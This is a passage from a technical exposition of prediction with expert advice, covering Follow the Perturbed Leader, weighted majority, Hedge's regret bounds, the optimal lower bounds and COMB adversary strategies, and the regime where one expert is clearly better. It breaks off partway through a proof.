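The repair that stays closest to FTL is to add random noise to the totals and then follow the leader as before. Hannan's randomised strategy from 1957 was of this kind, and Kalai and Vempala simplified it and extended it to a wider class of problems. In their version for experts, which they call Follow the Perturbed Leader (FPL), the learner does three things each round:

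1. For each expert, it draws a random bonus from an exponential distribution with mean 1/ε.
2. It subtracts the bonus from the expert's total loss.
3. It follows the expert with the lowest result.

A smaller ε means larger bonuses and more noise.

To see why this limits switching, suppose the learner draws the bonuses once, before the game, and keeps them. For a sequence of losses fixed in advance, this does not change the expected loss in any round. An expert leads the noisy totals if its bonus is above some threshold v, which depends on the other experts' bonuses and on all the experts' losses. If the leader then loses c, it stays in the lead as long as its bonus is above v + c. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, a bonus that is above v is also above v + c with probability e^(−εc), whatever v is. This probability is at least 1 − εc, so a leader that loses 1 stays in the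 lead with probability at least 1 − ε, even if the true totals are almost tied.

Adding this up over all rounds, the expected number of lead changes is at most ε times FPL's expected loss. The lead-change argument then applies to the noisy totals, with one extra cost. The noise may favour the wrong expert, and the learner can lose as much as the difference between the largest bonus and the best expert's bonus. On average, the largest of N bonuses is at most (1 + ln N)/ε and the best expert's is 1/ε, so the extra cost is at most (ln N)/ε. Together,

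expected loss ≤ L* + (ln N)/ε + ε × (expected loss).

The expected loss can't exceed T, so the regret is at most (ln N)/ε + εT. Choosing ε = √(ln N / T) makes the two terms equal and gives

expected regret ≤ 2√(T ln N).

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gets almost the same regret bound, 2√(T(1 + ln N)), using noise from repeated coin flips. Regret of order √(T ln N) is sublinear in T on every sequence, which neither FTL nor majority vote can guarantee.

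For two experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 53, and the bonuses average 38. FPL's expected regret is only about 7 on the alternating losses, where FTL's regret was 499.75. The half-point differences between A and B are tiny compared with the bonuses, so the learner follows each of them about half the time.

Redrawing the bonuses every round leaves the learner's expected loss the same but makes its actual loss more predictable. If the learner keeps one draw for all 1,000 rounds of the alternating sequence, there is a 98.7% chance that the two bonuses differ by more than ½, in which case it never switches and its regret is at most ½. In the remaining 1.3% of cases, it behaves exactly like FTL and loses nearly every round. Devroye, Lugosi and Neu (2013), in *Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation*, make the general point that a single reused draw has expected regret of the optimal order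 but a much less predictable outcome, while independent draws keep the regret close to its average. Fresh noise also protects against an opponent who watches the learner's choices and could otherwise work out the bonuses and exploit them.

FPL loses some of FTL's advantages. Its noise level needs tuning, and the best setting depends on T, although Hannan's approach of making the noise grow in proportion to √t avoids having to know T in advance. The noise also slows the learner down when one expert is much better than the others. Kalai and Vempala regard plain FTL as a natural and justifiable method, and consider the randomness necessary only for sequences in which the leader changes often.

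Like FTL, though, FPL only requires the learner to find the leader, which is a practical advantage. Suppose the experts are all the possible routes across a city. There may be too many to keep a total for each, but the learner can add noise to each road's total travel time and run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm on the noisy totals.

The noise can come from different distributions. Hartline notes that if it has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, following the perturbed leader is equivalent to Hedge, a form of multiplicative weights.

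## Multiplicative weights: shifting trust gradually

FTL is unstable because it puts all its weight on the leader, however small the lead. Multiplicative weights (MW) bases each expert's weight on how far it trails the leader. At η = 0.1, an expert one mistake behind has 90% of the leader's weight, and an expert 50 mistakes behind has less than 1%.

The proofs below all track the total weight of the experts. The total falls when the learner makes mistakes, but it never falls below the weight of the best expert. Together, these facts give an upper bound on the number of mistakes.

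### Halving: when one expert is perfect

Suppose one of the N experts never makes a mistake, but the learner doesn't know which one. The halving algorithm takes a majority vote among the experts who have not yet been wrong. Littlestone and Warmuth trace this kind of scheme to 1972 work by Barzdin and Freivalds.

Halving makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts are wrong, and the algorithm drops them. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M experts remain. The perfect expert is always among them, so N/2^M is at least 1 and M is at most log₂ N.

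If one of 1,000 experts is perfect, halving makes at most 9 mistakes over any number of rounds. FTL, which copies a single expert that has made no mistakes so far, could make 999, because each mistake may eliminate only the expert it copied. If 100 of the 1,000 are perfect, halving makes at most 3 mistakes.

### Weighted majority: when nobody is perfect

Halving runs out of experts if all of them make mistakes. Weighted majority avoids this because each mistake only multiplies an expert's weight by β = e^(−η), a factor between 0 and 1. The number of mistakes M then satisfies

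M ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

The proof is almost the same as for halving. The total weight starts at N. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side. That part shrinks by the factor β and the rest stays as it was, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of its previous value. In other rounds the total can't rise. After M mistakes, it is therefore at most N((1 + β)/2)^M. The best expert alone has a weight of β^(L*), so

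β^(L*) ≤ N((1 + β)/2)^M,

and taking logarithms gives the bound.

For β = ½, each mistake by the learner removes at least a quarter of the total weight, and the mistake bound is about 2.41(L* + log₂ N). Doubling the number of experts adds about 2.41 to the bound. With 100 experts, the best of whom makes 5 mistakes, weighted majority makes at most 28 mistakes, while FTL's bound with a fixed tie-breaking order is 599.

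The best β depends on how good the best expert is. These are the most mistakes the bound allows with 16 experts:

| β | L* = 0 | L* = 10 | L* = 100 | L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 43 | 389 | 3,856 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 33 | 250 | 2,419 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 74 | 259 | 2,108 |

A harsh penalty works well if some expert is nearly perfect. If even the best expert is often wrong, a mild penalty is better, because a few unlucky mistakes then don't shrink a good expert's weight too much.

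Weighted majority often does much better than its bound. In the earlier example of five rounds played 20 times, the bound is 52 mistakes, but the algorithm made 22. The proof covers the worst case, in which barely half of the weight is wrong whenever the learner errs, and no expert errs when the learner is right.

Still, the multiplier on L* is above 2 for every β. If the best expert is wrong in 30% of rounds, the bound allows the learner to be wrong in more than 60%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

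### Why a yes/no learner has to randomise

The factor of 2 applies to every deterministic rule, so a better proof would not remove it. The advice and past outcomes determine such a rule's next prediction, so an opponent who knows the rule can work out the prediction and choose the opposite outcome. The learner is then wrong in all T rounds.

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) combines this opponent with two experts, one who always predicts yes and one who always predicts no. Exactly one of them is wrong in each round, so over T rounds their mistakes add up to T and the better one makes at most T/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2.

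Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) note in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that randomizing the prediction removes the factor of 2, and that the bound then applies to the expected number of mistakes. If three quarters of the weight is on yes, the learner predicts yes with probability ¾. Sampling one expert by weight, as Hedge does, gives the same probabilities.

It helps because the chance of a mistake now matches the share of weight on the wrong experts. Weighted majority can make a certain mistake when only 50.1% of the weight is wrong. In the same round, Hedge has a 50.1% chance of a mistake, and the weights shrink just as much. Clément Canonne's lecture notes, *Lecture 12*, give the resulting bound as

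expected mistakes ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln N) / (1 − β).

With 16 experts, L* = 1,000 and β = 0.9, this is about 1,081, compared with 2,108 for the deterministic rule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in an essay also titled *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, objects that the randomised rule does not predict any better, and that its bound is lower only because the analysis assumes the opponent can foresee a deterministic prediction but not a coin toss. If the opponent had a copy of the random numbers, the advantage would disappear. He therefore expects the deterministic rule to do better on real problems, where the environment is usually not an opponent who can foresee the learner's predictions, provided some experts are better than chance. *The Power of Noise*, an essay responding to a debate between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, sides with Aaronson, who holds that randomness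 can be useful.

Yudkowsky is right about where the advantage comes from. In any single round, voting by weight does better than sampling if the wrong experts have less than half of the weight, and worse if they have more. Voting should therefore do well on favourable data, but this does not guarantee the deterministic rule sublinear regret. The choice between voting and sampling matters only when the learner must answer yes or no, since a learner that can make fractional predictions needs no random draw.

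### Hedge's regret bound

Hedge works for any losses between 0 and 1. Write W for the total weight, p_i for expert i's share of it, and H for Hedge's total expected loss. The proof has four steps:

1. W starts at N. It ends at e^(−ηL*) or more, because the best expert alone has that weight.
2. In a round where expert i has loss ℓ_i, W changes by the factor Σ p_i e^(−ηℓ_i).
3. Hedge's expected loss in that round is h = Σ p_i ℓ_i. By an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, the factor in step 2 is at most e^(−ηh + η²/8).
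4. Multiplying these factors over all T rounds shows that W ends at N e^(−ηH + η²T/8) or less.

The lower limit in step 1 can't exceed the upper limit in step 4. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Only the third step needs more explanation. As a function of η, the logarithm of Σ p_i e^(−ηℓ_i) equals 0 and has slope −h at η = 0. Its second derivative is the variance of the losses under some set of probabilities, which is at most ¼ because the losses lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm is therefore at most −ηh + ½ × ¼ × η², which is the exponent in step 3.

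The term (ln N)/η is the cost of not knowing at the start who is good. It is large when η is small, because the learner is then slow to leave the bad experts. The term ηT/8 is the cost of reacting too strongly to individual rounds. The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

η = √(8 ln N / T),

and the bound is then

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For four experts and 100 rounds, η is about 0.33 and the regret is at most 8.3. Each mistake then reduces an expert's weight by about 28%. Other learning rates give weaker bounds:

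| η | (ln N)/η | ηT/8 | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 1.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.33 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.69 (each mistake halves the weight) | 2.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 25.0 | 25.7 |

The tuning doesn't have to be precise. Using half or twice the best η raises the bound by only 25%.

Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is 83 for four experts, which is less than 1% of the rounds, and 263 for a million experts. This bound is a little over a third of the 2√(T ln N) bound for Follow the Perturbed Leader. No rule can guarantee a smaller multiple of √(T ln N) for all N and T. Freund and Schapire originally proved a weaker bound for Hedge, which is about 18 for four experts and 100 rounds if the learner knows nothing about L* in advance.

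On the half-point sequence that gave FTL a regret of 499.75 in 1,000 rounds, Hedge has a regret of about 9.5. Hedge also favours the wrong expert in every round after the first, but it follows that expert with a probability of only 50.9%, because the leader is never more than half a point ahead.

These bounds apply to Hedge's expected loss, but its actual loss also depends on the random draws. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual loss exceeds the expected loss by at most √((T/2) ln(1/δ)). For 100 rounds and 95% confidence, this adds 12.2 to the bound of 8.3. The result holds even against an opponent who sees the learner's earlier draws, because Hedge's probabilities depend only on the experts' losses, not on which experts it followed.

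### When the horizon is unknown

The best η depends on T, which the learner may not know. One solution is the doubling trick, in which the learner plays in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds. At the start of each block, it resets all the weights and picks the best η for that block's length. The regret is at most the sum of the bounds for the blocks. These bounds grow by a factor of √2 from one block to the next, so their sum is at most √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.41 times the bound for a known horizon. For four experts and 100 rounds, this gives a regret bound of 28.4.

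Forgetting everything at each restart is wasteful. The alternative is to let η fall over time, using √(8 ln N / t) in round t. With four experts, η then starts at 3.33 and reaches 0.33 in round 100. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a regret bound of

2√(T ln N / 2) + √(ln N / 8),

which is 17.1 in the same example, about twice the bound for a known horizon.

When η changes over time, the learner must recompute each weight as e^(−ηL), using the current η and the expert's total loss L, rather than multiply the previous weight by a new factor. This lets it shift weight quickly early on without permanently penalizing experts for their first few mistakes. More elaborate versions, such as the AdaHedge method of de Rooij and colleagues, set η from the losses seen so far.

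### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee needs three things:

- **Bounded losses.** If losses run from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 1, the learner can divide them all by 50, and the regret bound becomes 50 times as large. Without any limit, a single round could outweigh all the others.
- **A score for every expert in every round.** This is the full-information setting described earlier.
- **Honest scoring.** The learner competes with the expert who looks best in the recorded losses. If the records are wrong, this may not be the expert who was really best.

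Multiplicative weights does not need the experts to be independent, stable or competent. Arora and colleagues allow any correlation between the experts, and some or all of them may know nothing about the subject. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys a related family of methods that correct past mistakes instead of modelling the future. These methods also aim for guarantees that hold whatever outcomes occur.

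Unlike Condorcet's theorem, Hedge's regret bound does not assume that the experts are independent. Suppose that 100 out of 103 experts are copies of one another. A majority vote follows the copied expert in every round, however bad it is. Hedge's regret bound for 100 rounds is 15.2, compared with 8.3 if the copies are counted as one expert. If the copied expert is the best one, the copies lower the bound, because ln(N/k) replaces ln N when k experts tie for best.

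The guarantee holds even when an expert's past record doesn't predict its future one, although the best single expert may then be a less useful benchmark. Littlestone and Warmuth's variant for a changing best expert stops shrinking a weight once it falls below a small fixed fraction of the average weight, so an expert with a terrible start can regain influence quickly if it improves.

### The weights as Bayesian beliefs

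MW also has a probabilistic interpretation. Suppose someone picks one of the N experts at random and keeps the choice secret. In every round, the outcome is the hidden expert's prediction, flipped with probability ε < ½. The learner tries to identify the hidden expert from the experts' records.

If it is expert i, who has made L_i mistakes in t rounds, then exactly L_i of the outcomes flipped. The probability of this record is

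ε^(L_i) (1 − ε)^(t − L_i) = (1 − ε)^t × (ε/(1 − ε))^(L_i).

The factor (1 − ε)^t is the same for every expert and cancels out. By Bayes' rule, the probability that expert i is the hidden one is therefore proportional to (ε/(1 − ε))^(L_i). This is exactly the MW weight e^(−ηL_i), with

η = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

Halving the weight after each mistake corresponds to ε = ⅓. The halving algorithm, which rules an expert out after a single mistake, corresponds to ε = 0.

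Under this model, the side with more total weight is more likely to be right, so weighted majority is the best possible rule and random sampling only adds mistakes. This supports Yudkowsky's view for a learner who believes the model.

The model also explains why the MW weights differ from the log-odds weights in the section on majority vote. In that section, every expert had independent information about the outcome, so the learner had reason to keep listening to all the good ones. In this model, only the hidden expert matters, and the others' advice is useless once the learner knows who that is. MW with a fixed η therefore eventually concentrates on one of three equally good experts, even though a vote among them would be more accurate.

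The learning rate that gives the best worst-case bound corresponds to very noisy outcomes. For four experts and 100 rounds, η = 0.33 corresponds to ε ≈ 42%, and for 10,000 rounds ε rises to 49%. If the true ε were 10%, the correct η would be 2.2, and a lead of three mistakes would favour the leader by 729 to 1. At η = 0.33, the same lead gives odds of only 2.7 to 1. The lower rate slows learning when the model is right, although it protects the learner if the model is wrong.

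A learner with prior opinions about the experts can start with unequal weights, which Freund and Schapire call a "prior". If the starting weights add up to 1, Hedge's regret against expert i is at most ln(1/w_i)/η + ηT/8, where w_i is that expert's starting weight. Suppose the learner gives a favourite 0.7 and each of three others 0.1. Over 100 rounds at η = 0.33, the bound is 5.2 if the favourite is the best expert and 11.1 if another one is, compared with 8.3 for equal weights.

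The Bayesian model helps explain the weights, but the regret bound doesn't depend on it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi conclude that Bayesian decisions are robust in a strong sense here, because the bound holds for every individual sequence, including those that no hidden expert generated.

The logarithm of each weight is −η times the expert's number of mistakes, so the learner needs to store only one running total per expert. Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, count correct predictions instead, which leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. They use this simplicity to construct a two-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of neural network behind language models, that computes the weighted majority vote exactly in an idealised limit.

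### What if all the experts are poor?

The regret bound compares the learner only with the best single expert, so it guarantees little if all the experts are bad. If the best of four experts is wrong in 45% of 10,000 rounds, the bound allows Hedge to be wrong in up to 45.8%. Littlestone and Warmuth accept this limitation and advise starting with a pool that contains at least one expert that can handle the problem.

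Hedge with a fixed η can never have a lower expected loss than the best expert, which strengthens the objection. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi set this as an exercise, and the proof reuses the total weight. Since the exponential curve bends upwards, the factor in step 2 above is at least e^(−ηh), so the final total weight is at least N e^(−ηH). No expert has a loss below L*, so the final total is also at most N e^(−ηL*), and therefore H ≥ L*. In the earlier example where three experts took turns being wrong over 300 rounds, Hedge's expected number of mistakes is at least 100, while majority vote makes none.

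This doesn't apply to every form of MW. Weighted majority can beat all of its experts, and so can a weighted average under squared error. But neither is certain to, and the regret bound doesn't guarantee it.

The best reply is that the learner can choose what counts as an expert. For example, it can add the majority vote of the four experts as a fifth expert. Over 100 rounds, this raises Hedge's regret bound from 8.3 to 9.0, but the bound now applies to the vote as well as to each of the four. The learner can also add an opposite for every expert, who always makes the reverse prediction. The opposite of an expert who is wrong 80% of the time is right 80% of the time.

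Because the bound depends on the logarithm of N, the learner can add many more experts without raising it much. Ten experts can form 512 different committees with an odd number of members, counting each expert as a committee of one. If the learner treats every committee's majority vote as an expert, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds rises from 107 to 177. The extra 70 mistakes are worth risking if the best committee's error rate is more than 0.7 percentage points below that of the best individual. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* makes a similar case for large pools, using a gambler who watches other people bet on a horse race before placing a bet. With a billion people to learn from, the bound over 10,000 rounds is 322.

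A larger pool helps only if it contains a good expert, and the learner can usefully extend it only so far. Canonne considers a pool with one expert for each of the 2^T possible sequences of outcomes. One of them must be perfect, but halving's limit of log₂ N mistakes is then T, the total number of rounds. Hedge's regret bound becomes about 0.59T, which is more than the T/2 mistakes a learner would expect from ignoring the experts and tossing a coin.

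## The lowest regret any rule can guarantee

Hedge's regret is at most √(T ln N / 2) when the learning rate is tuned to the horizon. No proof can establish a much lower bound for Hedge. Another rule can improve the guarantee only by a constant factor, which approaches 1 as the number of experts grows.

### Regret from luck alone

Suppose every outcome is a fair coin flip, and each expert predicts by flipping its own coin. The advice is unrelated to the outcome, so every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average, whether it votes, copies the leader or uses weights. The best expert makes fewer, because one of the N experts will have been lucky.

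Each expert's number of mistakes has a mean of T/2 and a standard deviation of √T/2, and in a long game it is roughly normally distributed. The chance that a particular expert finishes z standard deviations below the mean is then roughly e^(−z²/2). Among N experts, we can expect about one to get that far when N × e^(−z²/2) = 1, which gives z = √(2 ln N). The luckiest expert therefore beats the learner by about

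(√T/2) × √(2 ln N) = √(T ln N / 2),

which is exactly Hedge's bound. This is an average over random sequences, so for any learner there must be at least one sequence on which its expected regret is this high.

The estimate of z is too high when N is small. These are more accurate figures for 10,000 rounds:

| Number of experts | Expected regret on coin flips | Hedge's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 59 |
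| 4 | 51 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 186 |
| 1,000,000 | 243 | 263 |

The ratio between the two columns slowly approaches 1, so when N and T are both large, random losses are as hard for the learner as any losses can be. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) describes this as well known. With few experts there is a gap, both because Hedge is suboptimal and because independent coin flips are not the hardest losses.

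None of the experts in this example has any skill, and no learner could have known which one would be lucky. If one expert really is better than the rest, a learner can achieve much lower regret.

### The worst case for multiplicative weights

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, show that MW's regret really can reach √(T ln N / 2). Their opponent plays in two phases. With two experts, A and B, it works like this:

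1. For most of the game, A and B take turns being wrong. When A errs, the two were tied beforehand, so Hedge loses ½ on average. B then leads by one mistake and has slightly more weight, and B errs next, which costs Hedge about ½ + η/4. Over the two rounds, each expert loses 1 and Hedge loses about 1 + η/4, so the regret grows by η/8 per round.
2. Near the end, A is wrong in every round and B is always right. Hedge moves its weight to B only gradually, which costs it about (ln 2)/η in total.

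The second phase is short compared with a long game, so the regret is close to ηT/8 + (ln 2)/η. Hedge's upper bound has the same two terms, so no choice of η avoids both. Over 1,000 rounds, with the best η of 0.074, the opponent can alternate for 938 rounds and let only A err in the last 62. Hedge's regret is about 18.1, compared with a bound of 18.6.

With a larger pool of experts, the opponent alternates losses between two halves of the pool and then gives a loss to every expert but one, which raises the regret from the second phase to (ln N)/η. If the number of experts is odd, the halves are unequal and the opponent falls slightly short of the bound.

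### The optimal rule for two experts

In Thomas Cover's 1965 solution for two experts, the hardest opponent tosses a coin every round to decide which expert is right and which is wrong. The gap between the experts therefore changes every round, whereas with a separate coin for each expert it would change in only half the rounds on average.

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) prove in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* that the hardest opponent can give every expert the same chance of a mistake in each round, so all learners do equally well against it. In Cover's game that chance is ½, so the learner loses ½ per round on average. If one expert leads alone, it also loses ½ on average, and the expected regret stays the same. If the two experts are tied, one of them is certain to be right, so the lowest total of mistakes doesn't rise and the expected regret grows by ½.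 The opponent should therefore make the experts tie for the lead as often as possible.

In Cover's game, the experts are tied before about 25 of the first 1,000 rounds, which gives a regret of about 12.6. In general the figure is

√(T/2π) ≈ 0.40√T.

A learner can guarantee this against every opponent, at least to a close approximation in long games. MW guarantees 0.59√T, which is 48% more.

The optimal learner follows each expert with the probability that it would finish in the lead if coin flips decided the rest of the game. Suppose one expert is 10 mistakes behind. With 400 rounds to go, it has about a 31% chance of finishing ahead, and with 25 rounds to go, about 2%. MW with η = 0.074 would follow it 32% of the time in both cases, because with a fixed learning rate the probability doesn't depend on how many rounds are left. Changing η doesn't fully fix this. Gravin and colleagues prove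 that no MW rule or mixture of MW rules is optimal.

### COMB

With more than two experts, it is harder to see which losses produce the most ties. In the same 2014 paper, Gravin and colleagues proposed a strategy for the opponent called COMB. The opponent ranks the experts by their records and tosses a coin. On heads, the experts ranked first, third, fifth and so on are right and the others are wrong. On tails, it is the other way round. When one expert is right, those ranked next to it are wrong, so the gap between the top two keeps changing. They conjectured that no opponent does better than COMB in long games, however many experts there are.

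It holds for up to four experts. Gravin and colleagues solved the case of three, and Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang (2019) proved it for four in *On the asymptotic optimality of the comb strategy*.

The first evidence against it came from a computer search by Chase (2019), in *Experimental Evidence for Asymptotic Non-Optimality of Comb Adversary Strategy*. With five experts, a slightly different pattern did better than COMB in games of up to 350 rounds, and it is already strictly better in a game of five rounds. In this pattern, a coin flip decides whether the first and third experts are right or the second, fourth and fifth are. COMB differs only in grouping the fifth expert with the first and third. With six experts, Chase found that an opponent who could switch between two patterns during a 13-round game did better than one who always used the same pattern, though only by about 0.001 of a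 mistake.

Proofs followed in 2026, mostly for a game that stops at random, with probability δ before each round. The game lasts about 1/δ rounds on average, so regret is measured in units of 1/√δ instead of √T. The expected time remaining never changes, so the best move depends only on the gaps between the experts' scores.

In a very long game, one round is tiny compared with the typical gap, and the game behaves like a continuous process. Let x_i be the learner's regret against expert i so far, in these units, and let u(x) be the expected final regret if both sides play optimally from there. Then u solves a partial differential equation:

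u(x) = max_i x_i + ½ × max_v (second derivative of u in direction v).

Each v is a set of experts who are right at the same time. The first term is the regret if the game stopped now, and the second is how much the opponent can still add to it. The opponent's best move is the v that attains the maximum, and the learner should follow expert i with probability equal to the slope of u in the direction x_i.

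*An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) solves this equation for five experts and proves that Chase's pattern is optimal from every position. COMB is optimal only when the top two experts are tied and the third and fourth are also tied. *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Kolliopoulos, 2026) gives the same solution, found independently.

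The five-expert solution doesn't refute the original conjecture by itself, because the conjecture was about games that start with all the experts tied, which is one of the positions where COMB's first move is optimal. Calder and Drenska have announced a separate proof that COMB is also suboptimal from a tied start with five or more experts.

For six or more experts, Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, proved in October that no fixed pattern is optimal from every position. The proof eliminates the candidates in three steps:

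1. Experts who are very far behind hardly affect the game, so a pattern that is optimal for six experts must also be optimal for the top five. It therefore has to begin like Chase's pattern.
2. When one expert is far ahead, an optimal pattern can group at most one other expert with the leader. This leaves only the pattern that sets the first and third experts against everyone else.
3. That pattern fails in positions where three experts share the lead and the rest are tied behind them.

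Choosing at random among fixed patterns doesn't help the opponent, and neither does changing the pattern according to the time left. The best opponent has to look at the size of the gaps as well as the ranking, and its exact strategy is still unknown.

### How far multiplicative weights is from the optimum

The lowest regret that any learner can guarantee in a long game is known exactly for up to five experts. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) gives the fixed-horizon value for five experts. The bound for multiplicative weights has the same coefficient, √(ln N / 2), in both games.

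| Number of experts | Optimum, random stopping (× 1/√δ) | Optimum, fixed horizon (× √T) | MW's bound (× 1/√δ or √T) | MW's bound above the fixed-horizon optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.399 | 0.589 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.532 | 0.741 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.555 | 0.627 | 0.833 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.613 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 30% |

The bound overstates MW's worst-case regret in the randomly stopped game. For two experts, Gravin and colleagues (2016) found that this regret is 0.391/√δ, only 11% above the optimum.

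For larger pools, only bounds on the optimum are known. With ten experts and random stopping, it lies between 0.719 and 0.894, while MW's bound is 1.073. Calder and Drenska show that, as N grows, the optimum approaches √π/2 ≈ 0.886 times MW's bound.

This last 11% comes from the random stopping. Regret grows like the square root of the game's length, and when the length is random in this way, the average of its square root is 0.886 times the square root of its average. With a fixed horizon, the optimum approaches MW's bound as the pool grows, so for large pools no rule can guarantee much less regret than MW does.

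When there are many experts, not knowing the horizon T in advance raises the lowest regret a rule can guarantee only slightly. Calder and Drenska cite a 2026 algorithm by Cai and colleagues that doesn't use T, and whose regret after any number of rounds t is at most √(t ln N / 2) times a factor that approaches 1 as N grows. The guarantee for MW with a falling learning rate was about twice as high.

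The optimal learner also differs from MW in how quickly it stops following experts who have fallen behind. In the randomly stopped game, Calder and Drenska find that once one expert is well ahead, the probability of following any of the others shrinks in proportion to e^(−√2 s), where s is the lead in units of 1/√δ. The rate is the same for any number of experts. In a game that lasts 1,000 rounds on average, the probability halves each time the lead grows by 15 or 16 mistakes.

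Suppose five experts in such a game have each made 100 more mistakes than a sixth. The optimal learner still follows one of the five about 1.2% of the time, while MW, with η set to give the best bound, does so about 0.003% of the time. The optimal learner follows them more often because the game could last long enough for one of them to catch up.

These differences are small when MW is used as a baseline. Over 10,000 rounds with five experts, no rule can guarantee a regret much below 69, and MW guarantees 90, a difference of 21 mistakes, or about 0.2% of the rounds. A method whose regret is far below 69 on some dataset may still be good, but its advantage depends on that data being easier than the worst case.

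## When one expert is clearly better

In the stochastic setting with a gap, the best expert's expected loss is lower than every other expert's by at least Δ. The rounds must be independent, but the experts' losses within a round may be correlated in any way. The hardest opponents for a learner leave no such gap, because they give every expert the same chance of a mistake.

Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, simulated ten independent experts with a gap of 0.1 between the best and the next best. One expert is wrong 30% of the time, two are wrong 40% and seven are wrong 50%. If the experts are answering yes/no questions, majority vote is wrong in about 40% of rounds, and its regret grows by about 102 every 1,000 rounds.

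Majority vote can beat the best expert even when there is a gap. In the earlier pool of 70%, 65% and 60% experts, the gap is 0.05, but the vote is more accurate than the 70% expert, so its regret keeps falling.

### Follow-the-Leader's regret stops growing

The best expert's lead grows by at least Δ per round on average, while chance fluctuations grow only like √t, so the best expert eventually takes the lead for good. FTL's regret is at most the number of lead changes, so it stops growing once the lead stops changing.

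With two experts and yes/no losses, we can calculate where it stops. FTL's regret grows by ½ in a round that starts with a tie and in which exactly one expert is wrong. In all other rounds it stays the same. By a standard result on random walks, a lead that drifts by Δ per round returns to zero so rarely that the experts are tied before only 1/Δ rounds on average, even in an endless game. The expected regret is therefore at most

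(probability that exactly one expert is wrong) / (2Δ).

If two experts make errors independently, one in 30% of rounds and the other in 40%, exactly one of them is wrong in 46% of rounds, and FTL's expected regret never exceeds 2.3. For the pool of ten, FTL's expected regret is at most 13.4, the sum of such bounds for the best expert's nine rivals. Majority vote's regret passes 13.4 after about 130 rounds.

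This sum grows in proportion to the number of rivals, but a concentration bound replaces N with ln N. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a particular rival has caught up with the best expert after t rounds is at most e^(−tΔ²/2), so the chance that any rival has done so is at most N e^(−tΔ²/2). The second bound is below 1 once t exceeds 2 ln N/Δ², and it keeps falling exponentially after that.

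Suppose that every rival's gap is exactly Δ, so that following a rival costs Δ per round on average. The first 2 ln N/Δ² rounds then cost FTL at most 2 ln N/Δ, and all later rounds together add at most 2/Δ + Δ. The total is

(2 ln N + 2)/Δ + Δ,

which is of order ln N/Δ. Rivals with larger gaps cost more per round but fall behind sooner. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, credit Degenne and Perchet with proving the same order for unequal gaps in 2016.

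Ballarin and colleagues also prove bounds for losses that depend on earlier rounds, as they often do in economic forecasting. These bounds are very loose. With four experts and a gap of 0.2, the main one for FTL is over 1,000, but in their simulations the amount of dependence made little difference to the regret. They also used FTL and other rules to combine neural networks' forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth. FTL and AdaHedge, a form of Hedge explained below, had substantially lower squared errors than the individual networks and conventional combinations such as the simple average.

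### The learning rate decides for multiplicative weights

The effect of the learning rate η is easiest to see when one of four experts is always right and the other three are always wrong. FTL's loss is ¾ in the first round and zero afterwards. With a constant η, Hedge's regret is about 42 if η is tuned for 10,000 rounds and about 417 if it is tuned for a million. If η falls over time as 2√(ln N/t), Hedge's regret is about 1.5 however long the game lasts.

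With a constant η, the bad experts keep a large share of the weight until they trail by about ln N/η. They fall behind by Δ per round, so this takes about ln N/(ηΔ) rounds. Each of those rounds adds up to about Δ to the learner's regret, so the total is about ln N/η regardless of Δ. For the η tuned to a known horizon, that is √(T ln N/8), or half of the worst-case bound, even when one expert is obviously better. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the regret in this situation is of order √(T ln N) both for constant η and for the doubling trick, which has to relearn which expert is best after every restart.

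For the falling rate η = 2√(ln N/t), they prove that with three or more experts

expected regret ≤ (4 ln N + 25)/Δ

after any number of rounds. The learner doesn't need to know Δ or T. This result measures regret against the expert with the lowest expected loss. Measuring it against L* adds at most 1.1/Δ once T is at least 4 ln N/Δ². The same learning rates also guarantee a regret of at most √(T ln N) on every sequence, which is √2 times the bound for a known horizon.

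### The two-phase argument

The proof splits the game at round t₀ = 8 ln N/Δ². Before t₀, noise may hide the best expert, so the proof uses the worst-case bound. This gives √(t₀ ln N) = √8 ln N/Δ, and rounding t₀ up to a whole number raises the bound to at most 4 ln N/Δ.

After t₀, Hedge does worse than the best expert only because some weight remains on the rivals. There are two ways in which a rival could still have a lot of weight after t rounds:

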